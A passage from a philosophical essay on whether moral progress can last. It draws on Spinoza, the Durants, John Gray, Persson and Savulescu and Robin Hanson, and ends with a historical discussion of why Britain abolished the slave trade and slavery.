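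But Spinoza's comparison with the Dutch suggests a narrower conclusion. The Dutch threw off Philip II of Spain and kept their republic. Spinoza says they succeeded because their assemblies, the States, had always held sovereignty and never handed it to the counts who governed the provinces. Their revolt therefore defended an arrangement they already had. The Dutch and the English were subject to the same passions, so the passions can't explain why only the Dutch revolt lasted. Spinoza's explanation is path dependence, since each people's earlier institutions and habits limited what it could do next.

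Later events also weaken the example. Even the Restoration didn't bring back the Star Chamber, a royal court that Parliament had abolished in 1641. In 1688, eleven years after Spinoza's death, another English king, James II, lost his throne. Parliament gave it to his daughter Mary and her husband William III, who had been the Dutch stadholder, a near-monarch, since 1672. Parliament also set legal limits on their power, so the English kept their monarchy and still got rid of much of the tyranny. Spinoza might well have approved, since he advised peoples to keep their existing form of government and wrote two chapters on how to make a monarchy safe for its subjects.

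### From returning passions to superficial change

A pessimist can argue, mostly from Spinoza's own claims, that all social change is superficial, meaning that rulers, doctrines and professed norms change while people's motives stay the same. Spinoza never states that conclusion himself. In the version below, the first six steps are his and the last two are additions.

1. Human beings are a small part of nature, and stronger outside causes will always produce passions in them.
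2. Knowing what is good restrains a passion only when that knowledge is itself the stronger affect, and often it isn't.
3. A multitude will therefore never live by reason alone.
4. People's natural affects are the same everywhere, and virtue has always been rare.
5. Experience has already shown every kind of state in which people can live in harmony.
6. Peoples who remove a tyrant usually get another, because the causes of tyranny remain.
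7. (Added) The same is true of every change in rulers, doctrines and professed norms. The motives behind the old evils survive the change and will produce those evils again.
8. (Added) Social change is superficial.

The conclusion depends on the added claim that the same motives will keep producing the same evils. Spinoza's examples support this for a people that kills its king and changes little else, but not for every kind of social change. His own theory of the state contradicts the general claim.

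### Same passions, different conduct

Spinoza's claim that people's natural affects are the same everywhere is part of his explanation of why some states contain more wickedness than others. If human nature is constant, it can't account for the difference, so he attributes it to the laws. In his view, a state with more crime has done less to promote harmony and has organised itself less wisely. He blames rebellion and lawbreaking mostly on the state, and gives it most of the credit when its subjects behave well.

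People's conduct can therefore change even if their motives don't. In Spinoza's model monarchy, for example, the general who commands a clan's whole army holds the post only in wartime and for a single year, and can never hold it again. This gives an ambitious general much less opportunity to take over the state, though it doesn't make him any less ambitious. Sharp points to a similar rule that nobody may own land privately. Under this rule, war threatens everyone about equally, so each citizen has the same reason to avoid it or to fight well.

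Spinoza took some of these ideas from the Dutch republican brothers Pieter and Johan de la Court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brothers wanted secret ballots, rotation of offices and an end to hereditary posts, so that rulers would have the same interests as the people they ruled. In the *Theological-Political Treatise*, Spinoza gives a further argument for democracy, that a majority of a large assembly will hardly ever agree on the same absurd plan.

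Spinoza sets out the general principle at the start of the *Political Treatise* that a state won't be stable if its safety depends on somebody's good faith. It has to arrange its affairs so that officials have no inducement to act badly, whether reason or passion leads them. Their motives make no difference to the state's security as long as they do the job properly. Europe's long decline in murder fits this principle well, if Buchanan and Powell are right about its cause.

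Spinoza can therefore allow for moral progress on the broad conception, provided he has a standard to judge it by. In the *Ethics* he denies that good and bad are qualities of things in themselves. The same music can be good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf. But he keeps the words, and calls good whatever we know will bring us closer to a model of human nature we have set ourselves. The *Political Treatise* describes the best state as one whose people live in harmony and use their reason. By this standard some states are much better than others, and a bad one could become good.

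Institutions can change which motives people act on. Spinoza says that people aren't born civil but become so, and that hope guides a free people more than fear does, while fear is stronger in a conquered people. The human capacity for these passions stays constant, but which ones move people from day to day depends partly on how they live. A reform that gave a frightened population something to hope for would change their motives as well as their laws.

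There is still a good reason for pessimism, because people who owe their better conduct to good arrangements may lose it when those arrangements fail. Spinoza thought that a state with constant rebellion, lawbreaking and fear of war was not much different from having no state at all. The Dutch had lived under a comparatively liberal republic for more than twenty years when a single military disaster was enough to lead a crowd of them to murder the de Witts.

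Someone also has to build good institutions, and lawmakers have passions too. Spinoza relies on experience and self-interest to explain how this happens. Practical politicians have learned, more from fear than from reason, to anticipate human wickedness, and a king is most secure when he attends to his people's welfare. This shows how good institutions could arise without good people, but it doesn't make them likely, because rulers often misjudge their own interests. Spinoza describes kings who are so afraid of their sons that they take care not to educate them well.

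Good institutions do not always outlast bad ones. In Spinoza's time, people said that the Turkish state had gone longer than any other without notable change, while democracies had been the least durable. Spinoza answers that this shows only how long slavery can last. He writes that a state whose subjects are too terrified to take up arms is without war but not at peace, and would be better described as a wasteland.

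### Can there still be progress?

Scholars disagree about how much room Spinoza leaves for progress. Michael Rosenthal's *The Siren Song of Revolution* (2013) gives a cautious reading. According to Rothman, Rosenthal's argument begins with the limits of human power. People can keep improving in matters that depend on their own nature, but much of life depends on fortune, which rises and falls. No law of nature guarantees that people will get better at living by reason, and no law of history raises states steadily from weaker forms to stronger ones. Rosenthal also finds a traditional cyclical pattern in Spinoza's history, in which England returns to monarchy and the Dutch assemblies recover the sovereignty they had always claimed. He therefore reads Spinoza as favouring reform over revolution for societies and improvement over transformation for individuals.

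A cyclical view would have been normal in Spinoza's time. According to a review of Dan Edelstein's *The Revolution to Come* in The Nation (2026), "revolution" meant something like a return to political origins until the Enlightenment idea of progress displaced that meaning. But *Sed de his satis* (2021), an article in *Crisis and Critique*, attributes to Spinoza a view in which political change is less predictable than a cycle. He thought an agreement to obey a government binds people only as long as it is useful to them, and on this reading any form of rule may change for the better or for the worse.

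Spinoza's metaphysics rules out any guarantee of progress that depends on a purpose in nature or history. He thought that people imagine nature to have purposes because they have purposes themselves. Ericka Marie Itokazu (2021), in *Temporality and History in Spinoza*, argues that theories of history with a goal require time to run in a line towards the future and human actions that could have gone otherwise. Spinoza rejects both, since he treats time as an aid to the imagination and holds that everything happens by necessity. He would therefore reject Kant's providence and Hegel's Spirit. Improvement could still come from ordinary causes, and Sauer's account of progress doesn't rely on a purpose either.

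Sharp starts from the same unchanging human nature but is more hopeful. Spinoza twice quotes Seneca's maxim that nobody has maintained a violent government for long. On Sharp's reading, this follows from the law that everything in nature strives to preserve itself. People therefore support a state only while it seems to serve their interests. Subjects of a violent government can't help being glad when it is harmed, and they will harm it themselves when they get the chance. The passions that threaten good governments therefore threaten tyrannies too. Sauer's motto, from Emerson, is almost the same claim about mismanagement.

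Sharp reads Spinoza's warnings about killing tyrants as advice about the dangers, not a rejection of radical change. Sharp argues that Spinoza wanted the gradual liberation of the whole multitude. Larger councils would bring more people into government, and better laws would tie each person's interests to everyone else's. Sharp calls this revolutionary in the sense used by Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who thought a rising class succeeds by representing wider interests than the class before it. Sharp admits that Spinoza tends to imagine this multitude as entirely male.

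Seneca's maxim supports only part of this hope. It implies that violent governments will fall, but not that better ones will follow, and in Spinoza's account of England the next ruler was no better. The maxim also fits badly with what Spinoza says about the Turks. Sharp describes the subjects of such states as slaves too diminished to overcome their condition. If rulers can reduce people to this, some violent governments can last a very long time, which is a serious exception for anyone worried about value lock-in.

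Ted Stolze, whom Rothman also discusses, thinks the passions can be constructive. When rulers openly rob and murder their subjects, fear turns into indignation, which Spinoza defines as hatred towards someone who has injured another person. Indignation can bring down a government, and because people share it, it can also unite them behind a new one. Rothman objects that indignation is still a form of hatred, which Spinoza says can never be good. It may free people from a tyrant without making them better able to govern themselves. Both points seem right. Anger at other people's suffering has started many reforms, but the crowd that killed the de Witts was presumably indignant too.

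Rothman agrees with Rosenthal that Spinoza's opposition to rebellion was serious, and thinks Sharp sets it aside too easily. Sharp argues that a revolution, unlike a change of regime, aims at freedom, so Spinoza's attacks on changes of regime need not apply to it. But Spinoza also condemned the English rebellion, and Rothman notes that Leon Trotsky counted Cromwell among the forces of historical progress.

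Rothman's main objection to Rosenthal is that reform presupposes progress just as much as revolution does. Rothman also thinks that human nature favours improvement, because people strive to preserve themselves and do so better when they think and act together. Rothman calls the evidence for a cyclical view anecdotal, and points out that Spinoza regarded the shape of time, whether a line or a circle, as something people imagine.

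Rothman is right about the cycles, because a few examples can't establish a law of history. Otherwise Rosenthal and Rothman are closer than Rothman suggests. Rosenthal denies that anything guarantees progress, but a reformer needs to believe only that progress is possible. Rothman accepts that human powers are limited and that success isn't assured. Neither reading supports the claim that social change is always superficial or gives us reason to count on progress.

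Sharp reads Spinoza as wanting a better state, while Rothman thinks Spinoza's principles lead beyond the state altogether. Rothman argues that states rely on fear, hope and obedience, which keeps citizens dependent and makes them less capable of running their own lives. Rothman expects reason to produce self-governing communities that grow from below and slowly make the state obsolete. The *Ethics* partly supports this, since it describes people who live by reason and agree with one another. But the *Political Treatise* says that people will never completely dissolve the civil order, and it treats a multitude living by reason alone as a fantasy. Sharp's account of gradual improvement within the state seems closer to what Spinoza expected.

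Rosenthal, Sharp and Rothman write about governments and revolutions, and none of them applies Spinoza's argument to the very long-term future. His proof that people are always subject to outside causes rests on an axiom about every individual thing in nature, so it would apply to our remote descendants however much they differed from us. But his list of particular passions, such as envy and the desire for revenge, describes people as he knew them and may no longer be accurate in ten thousand years.

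In his one remark in the *Ethics* about how people regard such distant times, Spinoza says that beyond a certain point we can no longer form a distinct idea of how far away something is, and everything past that point affects us equally faintly. We would therefore feel about as little for people living a thousand years from now as for people a million years from now, even if we knew that both would exist.

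## What other reasons are there to doubt lasting moral progress?

Spinoza inferred from a theory of nature that people will always have passions. The American historians Will and Ariel Durant reached a similar conclusion after decades of writing a history of civilisation. In *The Lessons of History* (1968), they say that human nature has changed little in recorded history, so technology only gives people new means to old ends, such as acquiring goods, pursuing sex, beating competitors and fighting wars. They also wonder whether people have outgrown intolerance or merely transferred it from religion to nation, ideology and race.

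The Durants still thought progress was real. They defined it as life's increasing control of its environment, and noted that white Europeans and Americans were living about three times as long as they had three centuries earlier. Infants are born no wiser than before, but each generation starts with a richer heritage of knowledge, law and art. The Durants thought civilisation would die if people stopped passing on this heritage for a single century. Control of the environment is a poor measure of moral progress, since people running a slave plantation can have a lot of it. But the Durants' examples also include trial by jury, religious freedom and the emancipation of women, which are moral gains by most standards. People can teach these to their children even if human nature never changes.

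### Can moral gains accumulate?

John Gray, a British political philosopher, doubts that a moral heritage can keep growing. In an interview with The Independent, *This Week's Big Questions* (2013), Gray defines progress as "cumulative, near-irreversible advance" and says it happens in science and technology but not in ethics or politics. He accepts that religious toleration was a great advance, but thinks people can lose such gains far more easily than they can lose a scientific discovery.

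Gray's *An illusion with a future* (2004) argues that human knowledge grows, but human needs stay much the same and conflict with each other. Justice clashes with mercy, for example, and personal autonomy with social cohesion. Gray regards ethics and politics as practical skills for coping with these conflicts, and thinks each generation has to learn them afresh. Growing knowledge also gives people more power to pursue their conflicting needs. His example is the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which science makes possible and old political conflicts motivate.

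Gray uses the ban on torture to show how fast a moral gain can disappear. In 2003 he published a satire recommending torture in the worldwide struggle for democracy and human rights, and many readers who recognized the satire found it perversely pessimistic. In 2004 photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq showed American soldiers abusing prisoners. A powerful democracy had dropped a moral rule very quickly, but the rule had not vanished. The photographs caused a scandal, Congress outlawed cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, and in 2009 President Obama ordered the CIA to close its secret prisons. Early modern courts that routinely tortured suspects caused no such scandals.

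Sauer's account of institutions is the best general reply to Gray. If laws store moral gains, a judge can throw out a forced confession without having worked out for herself why torture is wrong, much as an engineer can use a formula without being able to derive it. But a constitution, unlike a formula, works only if officials and voters are willing to uphold it. Stored moral gains are therefore less secure than stored scientific ones, which is part of what Gray claims. That doesn't mean they never build up. Kitcher, Buchanan and Powell all accept that moral gains are reversible, so Gray would have to show that losses cancel out gains in the long run, which examples of reversal can't establish.

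Gray also argues that belief in progress is a secular form of Christianity, which taught Europeans to think of salvation as an event in history. This may explain why people hold the belief, but it doesn't make the belief false. He concedes that the illusion has sometimes been benign, and asks whether people would have abolished slavery or prohibited torture without hope of a better future. The political theorist Jacob Levy also rejects the idea that political forms naturally progress. But in *The Perils of Believing in Progress*, Levy (2026) worries that few people will work for progress if it seems either impossible or inevitable.

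### Harm without malice

MacAskill is optimistic about the long-term future partly because he thinks people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do bad for its own sake. Most atrocities were a means to some other end or a side effect of pursuing one, and even sadists may partly want power or status. He infers that "eutopia", the best possible future, is much more likely than "anti-eutopia", the worst.

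Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept the claim about motives but reject the optimism. They point out that we can learn little about the futures in between by comparing the extremes. If the best future had a chance of one in a hundred and the worst a chance of one in ten thousand, the best would be a hundred times as likely, but almost 99 per cent of the probability would lie elsewhere, and most of that could belong to futures that are bad but not the worst.

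Persson and Savulescu mainly argue that harming is easier than benefiting. A living body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can make the whole fail. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill or injure dozens of people today by driving into them, but hardly anyone could save that many. Chances to do so, such as by stopping a terrorist with a bomb, are rare and depend on what other people do. Persson and Savulescu think this also explains why technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no device that could do comparable good.

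They argue that harm is likely because people are partial to themselves and those close to them, and will pursue a small benefit for these few even when the means or side effects do greater damage to others. A government could start a nuclear war to gain power or wealth without wanting anyone's suffering for its own sake. Mistakes also make harm more likely. Complicated systems can go wrong in more ways than they can go right, so unforeseen effects are usually bad, and wishful thinking leads people to underestimate the harm their own projects might do.

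The harm may also outweigh the good in intensity and duration. MacAskill grants that the worst experiences are worse than the best ones are good. A good life needs food, shelter and medicine every day, whereas a single killing causes a permanent loss. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that a single act can also bring a permanent benefit, since painlessly ending a miserable life would permanently end the misery. They set that case aside because longtermists hope for a future that is better than no future at all.

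Their claim about technology seems too strong. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, which had killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. Great harm is still easier to cause, since eradication took many thousands of people several decades and a few people could start a nuclear war in an afternoon. More seriously, harms that are easy to cause can still be rare. Every driver could run into a crowd, but almost none do, partly because law, habit and sympathy restrain them. For ordinary harms, then, many small benefits may outweigh a few easy injuries. This reply fails for harms that nobody could recover from, because a single one would outweigh all those benefits. The argument therefore gives a strong reason to fear catastrophe but a much weaker reason to expect everyday morals to get worse.

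Persson and Savulescu also doubt that a lock-in would help. They agree with MacAskill that values can become fixed. For example, early Christian communities could have taken various views on infanticide, but once they had settled on one, it hardly changed for over a millennium. Locking in a concern for the long-term future would improve that future's prospects, but the concern would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and few people care strongly about an abstract ideal about generations they will never meet. MacAskill writes that even he took a long time to accept longtermism. Most people are less motivated and less well informed than he is, so Persson and Savulescu expect them to keep favouring their own groups and the near future, which also makes it hard to cooperate on problems like climate change.

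Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, which means using any safe and effective method, including biological ones, to make people less partial. People may also need cognitive enhancement to predict the consequences of their actions better. Unlike Kant or Singer, Persson and Savulescu would not rely on people to reason their way out of partiality.

One difficulty with the proposal is that people who are themselves partial would have to design and distribute the enhancement. A government might prefer to make its citizens more loyal to the nation, and parents might not want children who cared as much about strangers as about their family. Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests that partiality also varies with circumstances, so peace and public health may reduce it without any change to human biology. This is a good reason to doubt that enhancement is necessary.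 But a catastrophe such as a major war or an engineered plague would create the conditions in which, on their theory, people care least about outsiders.

### Cultures that hardly ever die

Robin Hanson argues that values used to stay useful to the groups that held them because groups with harmful values tended to disappear. He thinks this process has largely stopped, so values can now change without staying useful. He calls this cultural drift. His argument doesn't depend on people being selfish or on human needs staying the same.

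Hanson's *Our Big Oops* (2025) compares cultural evolution to driving. A driver can stay on a winding road only if the speed is moderate and the steering works. Cultural evolution likewise needs enough variety between cultures, enough selection among them, and surroundings that don't change too fast. Hanson says all these conditions held three hundred years ago. Humanity lived in hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which were largely independent, changed slowly, and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it.

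Nation-states later merged these peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and Hanson thinks those have since merged into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of wealth, medicine and peace, cultures hardly ever die. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so even a custom that suits conditions today may not suit them for long.

Hanson thinks technology and business practices are still improving rather than drifting, because a company can try a new way of working, see the results and drop it if it fails. But as he notes in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (2026), cultures punish people who deviate from their norms, so a few people can't easily try out a different set of basic moral norms. Some of the resulting drift is random, but Hanson thinks some is predictable, because people return to the ways of their forager ancestors once the pressures that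 turned foragers into farmers weaken. He expects this to bring more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, religion and self-control.

In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (September 2026), Hanson concedes that lost variety, weak selection and rapid change don't explain why cultures have decayed so fast. He now puts most of the blame on moral innovation. Scientists and inventors had gained prestige from changing things, and artists, philosophers and political thinkers began to compete with them by proposing bold changes of their own. But an engineer soon learns whether a new pump works, while the effects of a new marriage norm on a whole society may take a century to appear. He argues that people should innovate only as fast as they get feedback. In his 2022 review of MacAskill, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson had doubted that expert deliberation has done much to change values.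 The newer essay gives intellectuals more influence, but says they rewarded changes for being intriguing and compelling, without evidence that these kept a culture healthy over the long run.

Falling birth rates are Hanson's main evidence. *Five Slogans* puts the peak in annual births in 2016 and predicts that world population will start falling in about thirty years, after which innovation would come to a halt. The United Nations' 2024 projection, however, has population growing until the 2080s. Meanwhile, the Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious groups with large families, are doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would become about 13 billion people in three centuries. A small group could thus come to dominate quickly, but the forecast depends heavily on birth rates and religious discipline staying the same for about fifteen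 generations.

Adaptive values, which help a culture survive and spread, need not be good. Hanson's examples of recent changes in norms include the rejection of slavery and of corporal punishment. Even if he is right that nobody tested how these changes affect a culture's survival, they could still be moral progress. He answers that values last only if the cultures that hold them do, so people who want democracy or gender equality to survive should make them part of a culture that will. This is sensible advice, but it gives no way to judge which values deserve to survive.

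Cultures may also adopt better customs without other cultures dying out. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer says that people deliberately move to places that treat them better and copy customs that work, so human interests help select which customs spread. Emperor Otto I granted privileges to the German town of Magdeburg in the tenth century, and over the following centuries more than eighty cities copied its laws and civil institutions. Under those laws, a court could no longer hold a man responsible for a murder his son had committed. This was fairer and deterred crime better, because murderers couldn't shift the penalty onto their relatives. The other cities adopted the law without Magdeburg having to conquer them or let them starve.

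This reply is strong where the benefits are easy to see, but weaker for slow effects, since a family that copies its neighbours' comfortable habits can't see what those habits will do to the population in two hundred years. Hanson accepts that people still copy those with high status, but thinks the marks of status are drifting too.

People nonetheless get feedback on some norms within decades. A reader commenting on *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* lists practices that people tried and then dropped, including child labour in factories and giving mothers sole custody after divorce. The reader adds that observation and research weakened the prejudice against gay couples raising children. People evidently can learn from moral experiments when they see the results in the lives of people they know. Hanson's worry is best limited to norms whose harms take longer than a lifetime to appear.

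The psychologist Edison Tan agrees that societies are losing variety but gives nearly the opposite cause. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) argues that competition has become too intense and rewards proxies, the easily measured stand-ins for what people actually want. For instance, a university that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish might end up with many papers but few new ideas. The competitors who score best on the proxy then crowd out the rest, and societies lose the variety they need to adapt later.

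The disagreement affects whether Hanson's remedies would help. *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026) says it might be better for people to guide cultural evolution deliberately, and Hanson has proposed institutions for doing so rather than bringing back famine and war. One would let capitalism run nearly every area of life. Another would have small groups follow betting markets that estimate how well the groups will survive and spread. If Tan is right, both could make things worse, because a market price is also a proxy. Hayek, whom Hanson quotes in *More Fatal Conceits*, is more modest. He thinks reason may criticise inherited morals and even reject some of them, but cautiously and "in a piecemeal way". That fits the evidence about feedback better than a freeze on moral change or rapid change everywhere at once.

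### Judging the past by our own standards

Prinz's point about conversion, that people judge a moral change by the values it gave them, casts doubt on any report of progress. Suppose a coin toss decided which new values a society adopted. Whichever way it landed, the descendants would regard their ancestors as backward. Since they would see progress either way, their seeing it is no evidence that it happened.

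In *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle*, Hanson suggests that modern people give extra weight to moral positions that support a story of moral progress. If so, belief in progress influences which moral standards people adopt, and judging by those standards then seems to confirm the belief.

In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer answers that people also judge past science and technology by present criteria, since they have no others, and nobody concludes that medical progress is an illusion. He also denies that the choice between old and new standards is arbitrary. If a society of chess players woke up as poker players, they would have no good reason to look down on chess. But they would have learned something if chess had suited only some of them, the others had demanded rules more like poker's, and the players had tried these rules a few at a time and found that they suited more people. Sauer thinks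 moral change usually happens in this second way, with new standards growing out of dissatisfaction with the old.

The comparison with science helps less than it seems to, because a vaccine protects people whatever they believe about medicine, but no similar test shows that equality is better than hierarchy. Sauer's chess story is more persuasive because the players had complaints under the old rules and the new rules dealt with them. Growing out of earlier standards wouldn't be enough by itself, since drift could also proceed by small steps, each of which people at the time approved. The white Americans Myrdal described, who professed equality while practising segregation, were failing by a standard they already held. When such people give up segregation, a critic can call it an improvement without relying on a later generation's values.

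Gray, though a pessimist, gives another answer. In *An illusion with a future*, he argues that people can judge other cultures and periods because human beings share some goods and evils as members of one species. No way of life is best for everybody, he writes, "but some are bad for everyone". People don't need modern values to see that famine, torture and the death of children are bad, and most earlier societies would have agreed, at least about their own families. A society that reduces these evils has improved by a standard that doesn't depend on the course history took.

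These shared evils cover only part of morality. They don't settle how much social cohesion is worth giving up for more individual freedom, or whether modern sexual ethics improves on older codes. Gray himself thinks that basic values will always conflict and that no single ranking of them is right for everyone. On such questions, satisfaction with present values remains weak evidence that they are better than earlier ones.

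### What each doubt predicts

If Gray is right, the distant future will look morally much like the past, with some free societies, some tyrannies, and no long-term trend toward either. A study of his thought published by E-IR quotes him as saying that freedom is "recurrently won and lost" and that there is no reason to think the cycle will ever end. Moral gains that lasted through wars and depressions, when people have most reason to abandon them, would be evidence against Gray.

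By Persson and Savulescu's argument, history might end badly rather than move in cycles. Even a small yearly risk becomes large over enough time. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding one for five thousand. Morals could improve for centuries and the outcome could still be terrible, so a long run of moral progress would not refute their argument unless it also reduced the risk.

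Hanson expects civilisations to rise and fall too. *Our Big Oops* predicts that the descendants of the Amish or the Haredim would eventually build a rich and peaceful world culture, which would then drift as well. Unlike Gray's cycle, this process needn't keep returning to the same moral conflicts. Values that change at random tend to move further from where they started, so each civilisation might prize things that the previous one would have found strange or repellent.

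The circularity objection does not imply any particular course of events. Someone who fully accepted it would say there is no fact about whether any of these futures is better or worse than the present, so they would have to give up talk of moral decline as well as progress. They would expect only that people in each period will mostly approve of their own values.

Moral enhancement would affect only some of these predictions. Less partial people might handle Gray's conflicts more gently and would run fewer of the risks that worry Persson and Savulescu. They could still drift if they changed their norms faster than they could learn the effects.

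## Was the abolition of slavery the work of reason or of chance?

Optimists and pessimists about moral progress both cite the abolition of slavery. Slavery was legal across most of the world in 1750 and is legal nowhere today, which to optimists looks like a clear case of people reasoning their way out of a great wrong. Pessimists point out that slavery had existed for thousands of years before anyone organised a movement to end it everywhere, and some historians think that movement might never have begun. Most of the debate concerns Britain, whose ships dominated the Atlantic slave trade in the late eighteenth century and whose navy later suppressed it.

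### From Quaker protest to emancipation

The Quakers, a Protestant group committed to pacifism and plain living, were the first community to question slavery consistently. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a written protest to their local Quaker meeting, but many Quakers owned or traded slaves and nothing came of it. Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, was harder to ignore. Wyman-McCarthy describes his protests as guerrilla theatre in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. At a Quaker gathering in 1738, Lay ran a sword through a hollow book with a bladder of red juice inside, so that it seemed to bleed.

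In 1758, the year before Lay died, Philadelphia's Quakers began to penalise members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they barred slave owners from membership. By then Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher, was sending antislavery pamphlets all over the colonies and England.

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country collecting evidence for the committee, and William Wilberforce spoke for it in Parliament. Within a few years Parliament was receiving large numbers of petitions, and many households had stopped buying slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution then stalled the campaign, and Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807.

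Slavery itself continued in the colonies until Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833. The act paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending, and gave the slaves nothing. It also made most of them work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. France abolished slavery for good in 1848, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Saudi Arabia followed only in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980.

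### Did slavery stop paying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that economic interest drove British abolition. He thought that slavery's profits had helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, but that by the early nineteenth century the West Indian colonies were in decline and British manufacturers who wanted free trade no longer needed them.

Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) and later work undermined the claim about decline by showing that the slave economy was still very profitable when Parliament acted against it. British colonies were producing more sugar than the rest of the world combined. Slavers took more Africans across the Atlantic in the 1820s than in any other decade except the 1780s, even though Britain had left the trade. Emancipation then raised the price of sugar in British shops by about half. In an interview with 80,000 Hours,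 the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, says MacAskill makes a straw man of Williams. It accepts that there are good reasons to question Williams, but says MacAskill treats moral and economic causes as if they worked separately, and never discusses capitalism. It also objects that MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn called his findings consistent with a strong version of "the Williams thesis". This last objection seems to confuse two theses. Blackburn's book ends in 1800 and deals with how far slavery helped to finance British industry. A historian can agree with Williams about that and still deny that falling profits caused abolition.

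The essay's general point is stronger, because an economy can change who holds power without making slavery unprofitable. Brown is sceptical of economic explanations, but says the best one would start with people who could afford to take part in politics but not to own slaves, and who resented slave owners. The Reform Act of 1832 gave many more such people the vote. Its purpose had nothing to do with slavery, but the Parliament elected under it was much more open to abolitionists than earlier ones.

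Mechanisation might also have eventually made slavery pointless. MacAskill doubts this, since farms in the American South didn't widely mechanise the cotton harvest until after the Second World War. Slaves have also worked as servants, soldiers, craftsmen and officials, and owners have very often used them for sex. Mechanisation would probably have reduced the number of slaves, but it gives little reason to think slavery would have disappeared.

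### Why an old argument found an audience

Moral argument alone can't explain the timing of abolition, because the main arguments were old. Roman and medieval lawyers had already held that slavery was contrary to nature, and Europeans had been discussing natural rights for centuries without applying them to Africans. Some earlier critics had attacked particular practices without demanding an end to slavery everywhere. In sixteenth-century Spain, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. Muslim reformers in West Africa later tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians.

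Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) explains what changed. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the book is about who founded the British campaign, how they came together and why they chose the slave trade as their target. His answer begins with the quarrel that led to the American Revolution. Colonists who objected to British taxes appealed to their natural rights, and Benezet and other Quakers asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves.

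Brown told 80,000 Hours that most of these politicians did not want to free anybody and were using slavery to discredit their opponents. But by blaming each other for slavery, they began to treat it as something people had chosen rather than just the way the world worked. If supporting slavery was shameful, opposing it could show that a person or a nation was virtuous, which is the "moral capital" of Brown's title. After Britain lost the war in 1783, some of its elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and a campaign against the slave trade offered a way to restore its good name.

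Quakers were well placed to begin such a campaign. They had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, and in Pennsylvania they saw slavery but did not depend on it. In the northern colonies slaves were usually 5 to 10 per cent of the population and did much the same work as poor whites. In Barbados, where the whole society depended on sugar and slavery, Quakers quickly silenced the few among them who objected.

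This account fits Singer's theory fairly well, since it describes people who had to answer in public for a contradiction in their principles. But the argument worked best on people who had little to lose. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, while the southern states kept slavery until they lost a war over it. In Britain, Brown says, signing a petition against slavery required almost no sacrifice, but Britons later paid for abolition through higher sugar prices, compensation to slave owners and sixty years of naval patrols. By one estimate, enforcing the ban on the slave trade cost Britain almost 2 per cent of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867. Moral conviction, or at least the wish to appear moral, therefore affected what the country was willing to pay for.

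### Honour and self-respect

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah centres his explanation on that wish. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he argues that people often give up a cruel practice when they come to see it as a disgrace, even if they have long known it was wrong. Appiah told Five Books that the exchange of insults between Americans and Britons tied British honour to the slave trade, so Wilberforce could appeal to national honour when he asked Parliament to end the trade.

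Honour also helps to explain why people with no vote and no investments opposed slavery. According to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*, Appiah thinks British workers opposed plantation slavery because it implied that hard physical labour was degrading, which insulted them too. Many of these workers were racists, so their opposition to slavery did not depend on believing in racial equality and is weak evidence that reasoning had made them more impartial.

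A historian of slavery who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books praised its account of national honour and free labour but doubted that honour is the only way to remove social evils. Honour also needs moral argument to direct it, because critics can shame a nation for trading slaves only if its people already half believe that the trade is wrong. Honour can serve bad ends too, as when European governments in the late nineteenth century used their reputation as enemies of slavery to justify conquering much of Africa.

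### The slaves' part

Slaves could see that slavery was wrong without Quakers telling them. In 1791 they revolted in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and French officials there proclaimed their freedom in 1793. The government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies the next year. Napoleon restored slavery elsewhere in 1802, but his army failed to retake Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804.

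Slave revolts influenced Britain's decision to emancipate slaves more than its 1807 decision to abolish the slave trade. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied the campaign for lessons about helping animals, reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings played no major part in the 1807 decision. Opponents of abolition invoked that threat far more often than supporters did. A large rebellion in Jamaica over Christmas 1831, however, persuaded many members of Parliament that slavery itself was endangering the colonies.

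In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill leaves out revolution, war and buying off the slave owners, and that he celebrates Lay without mentioning Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolt in Saint-Domingue, or Abraham Lincoln. This isn't entirely fair, because MacAskill does discuss the compensation and the Jamaican rebellion. But leaving out the American case is a serious omission. Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, about five times as many as Britain freed, and it took a civil war to free them.

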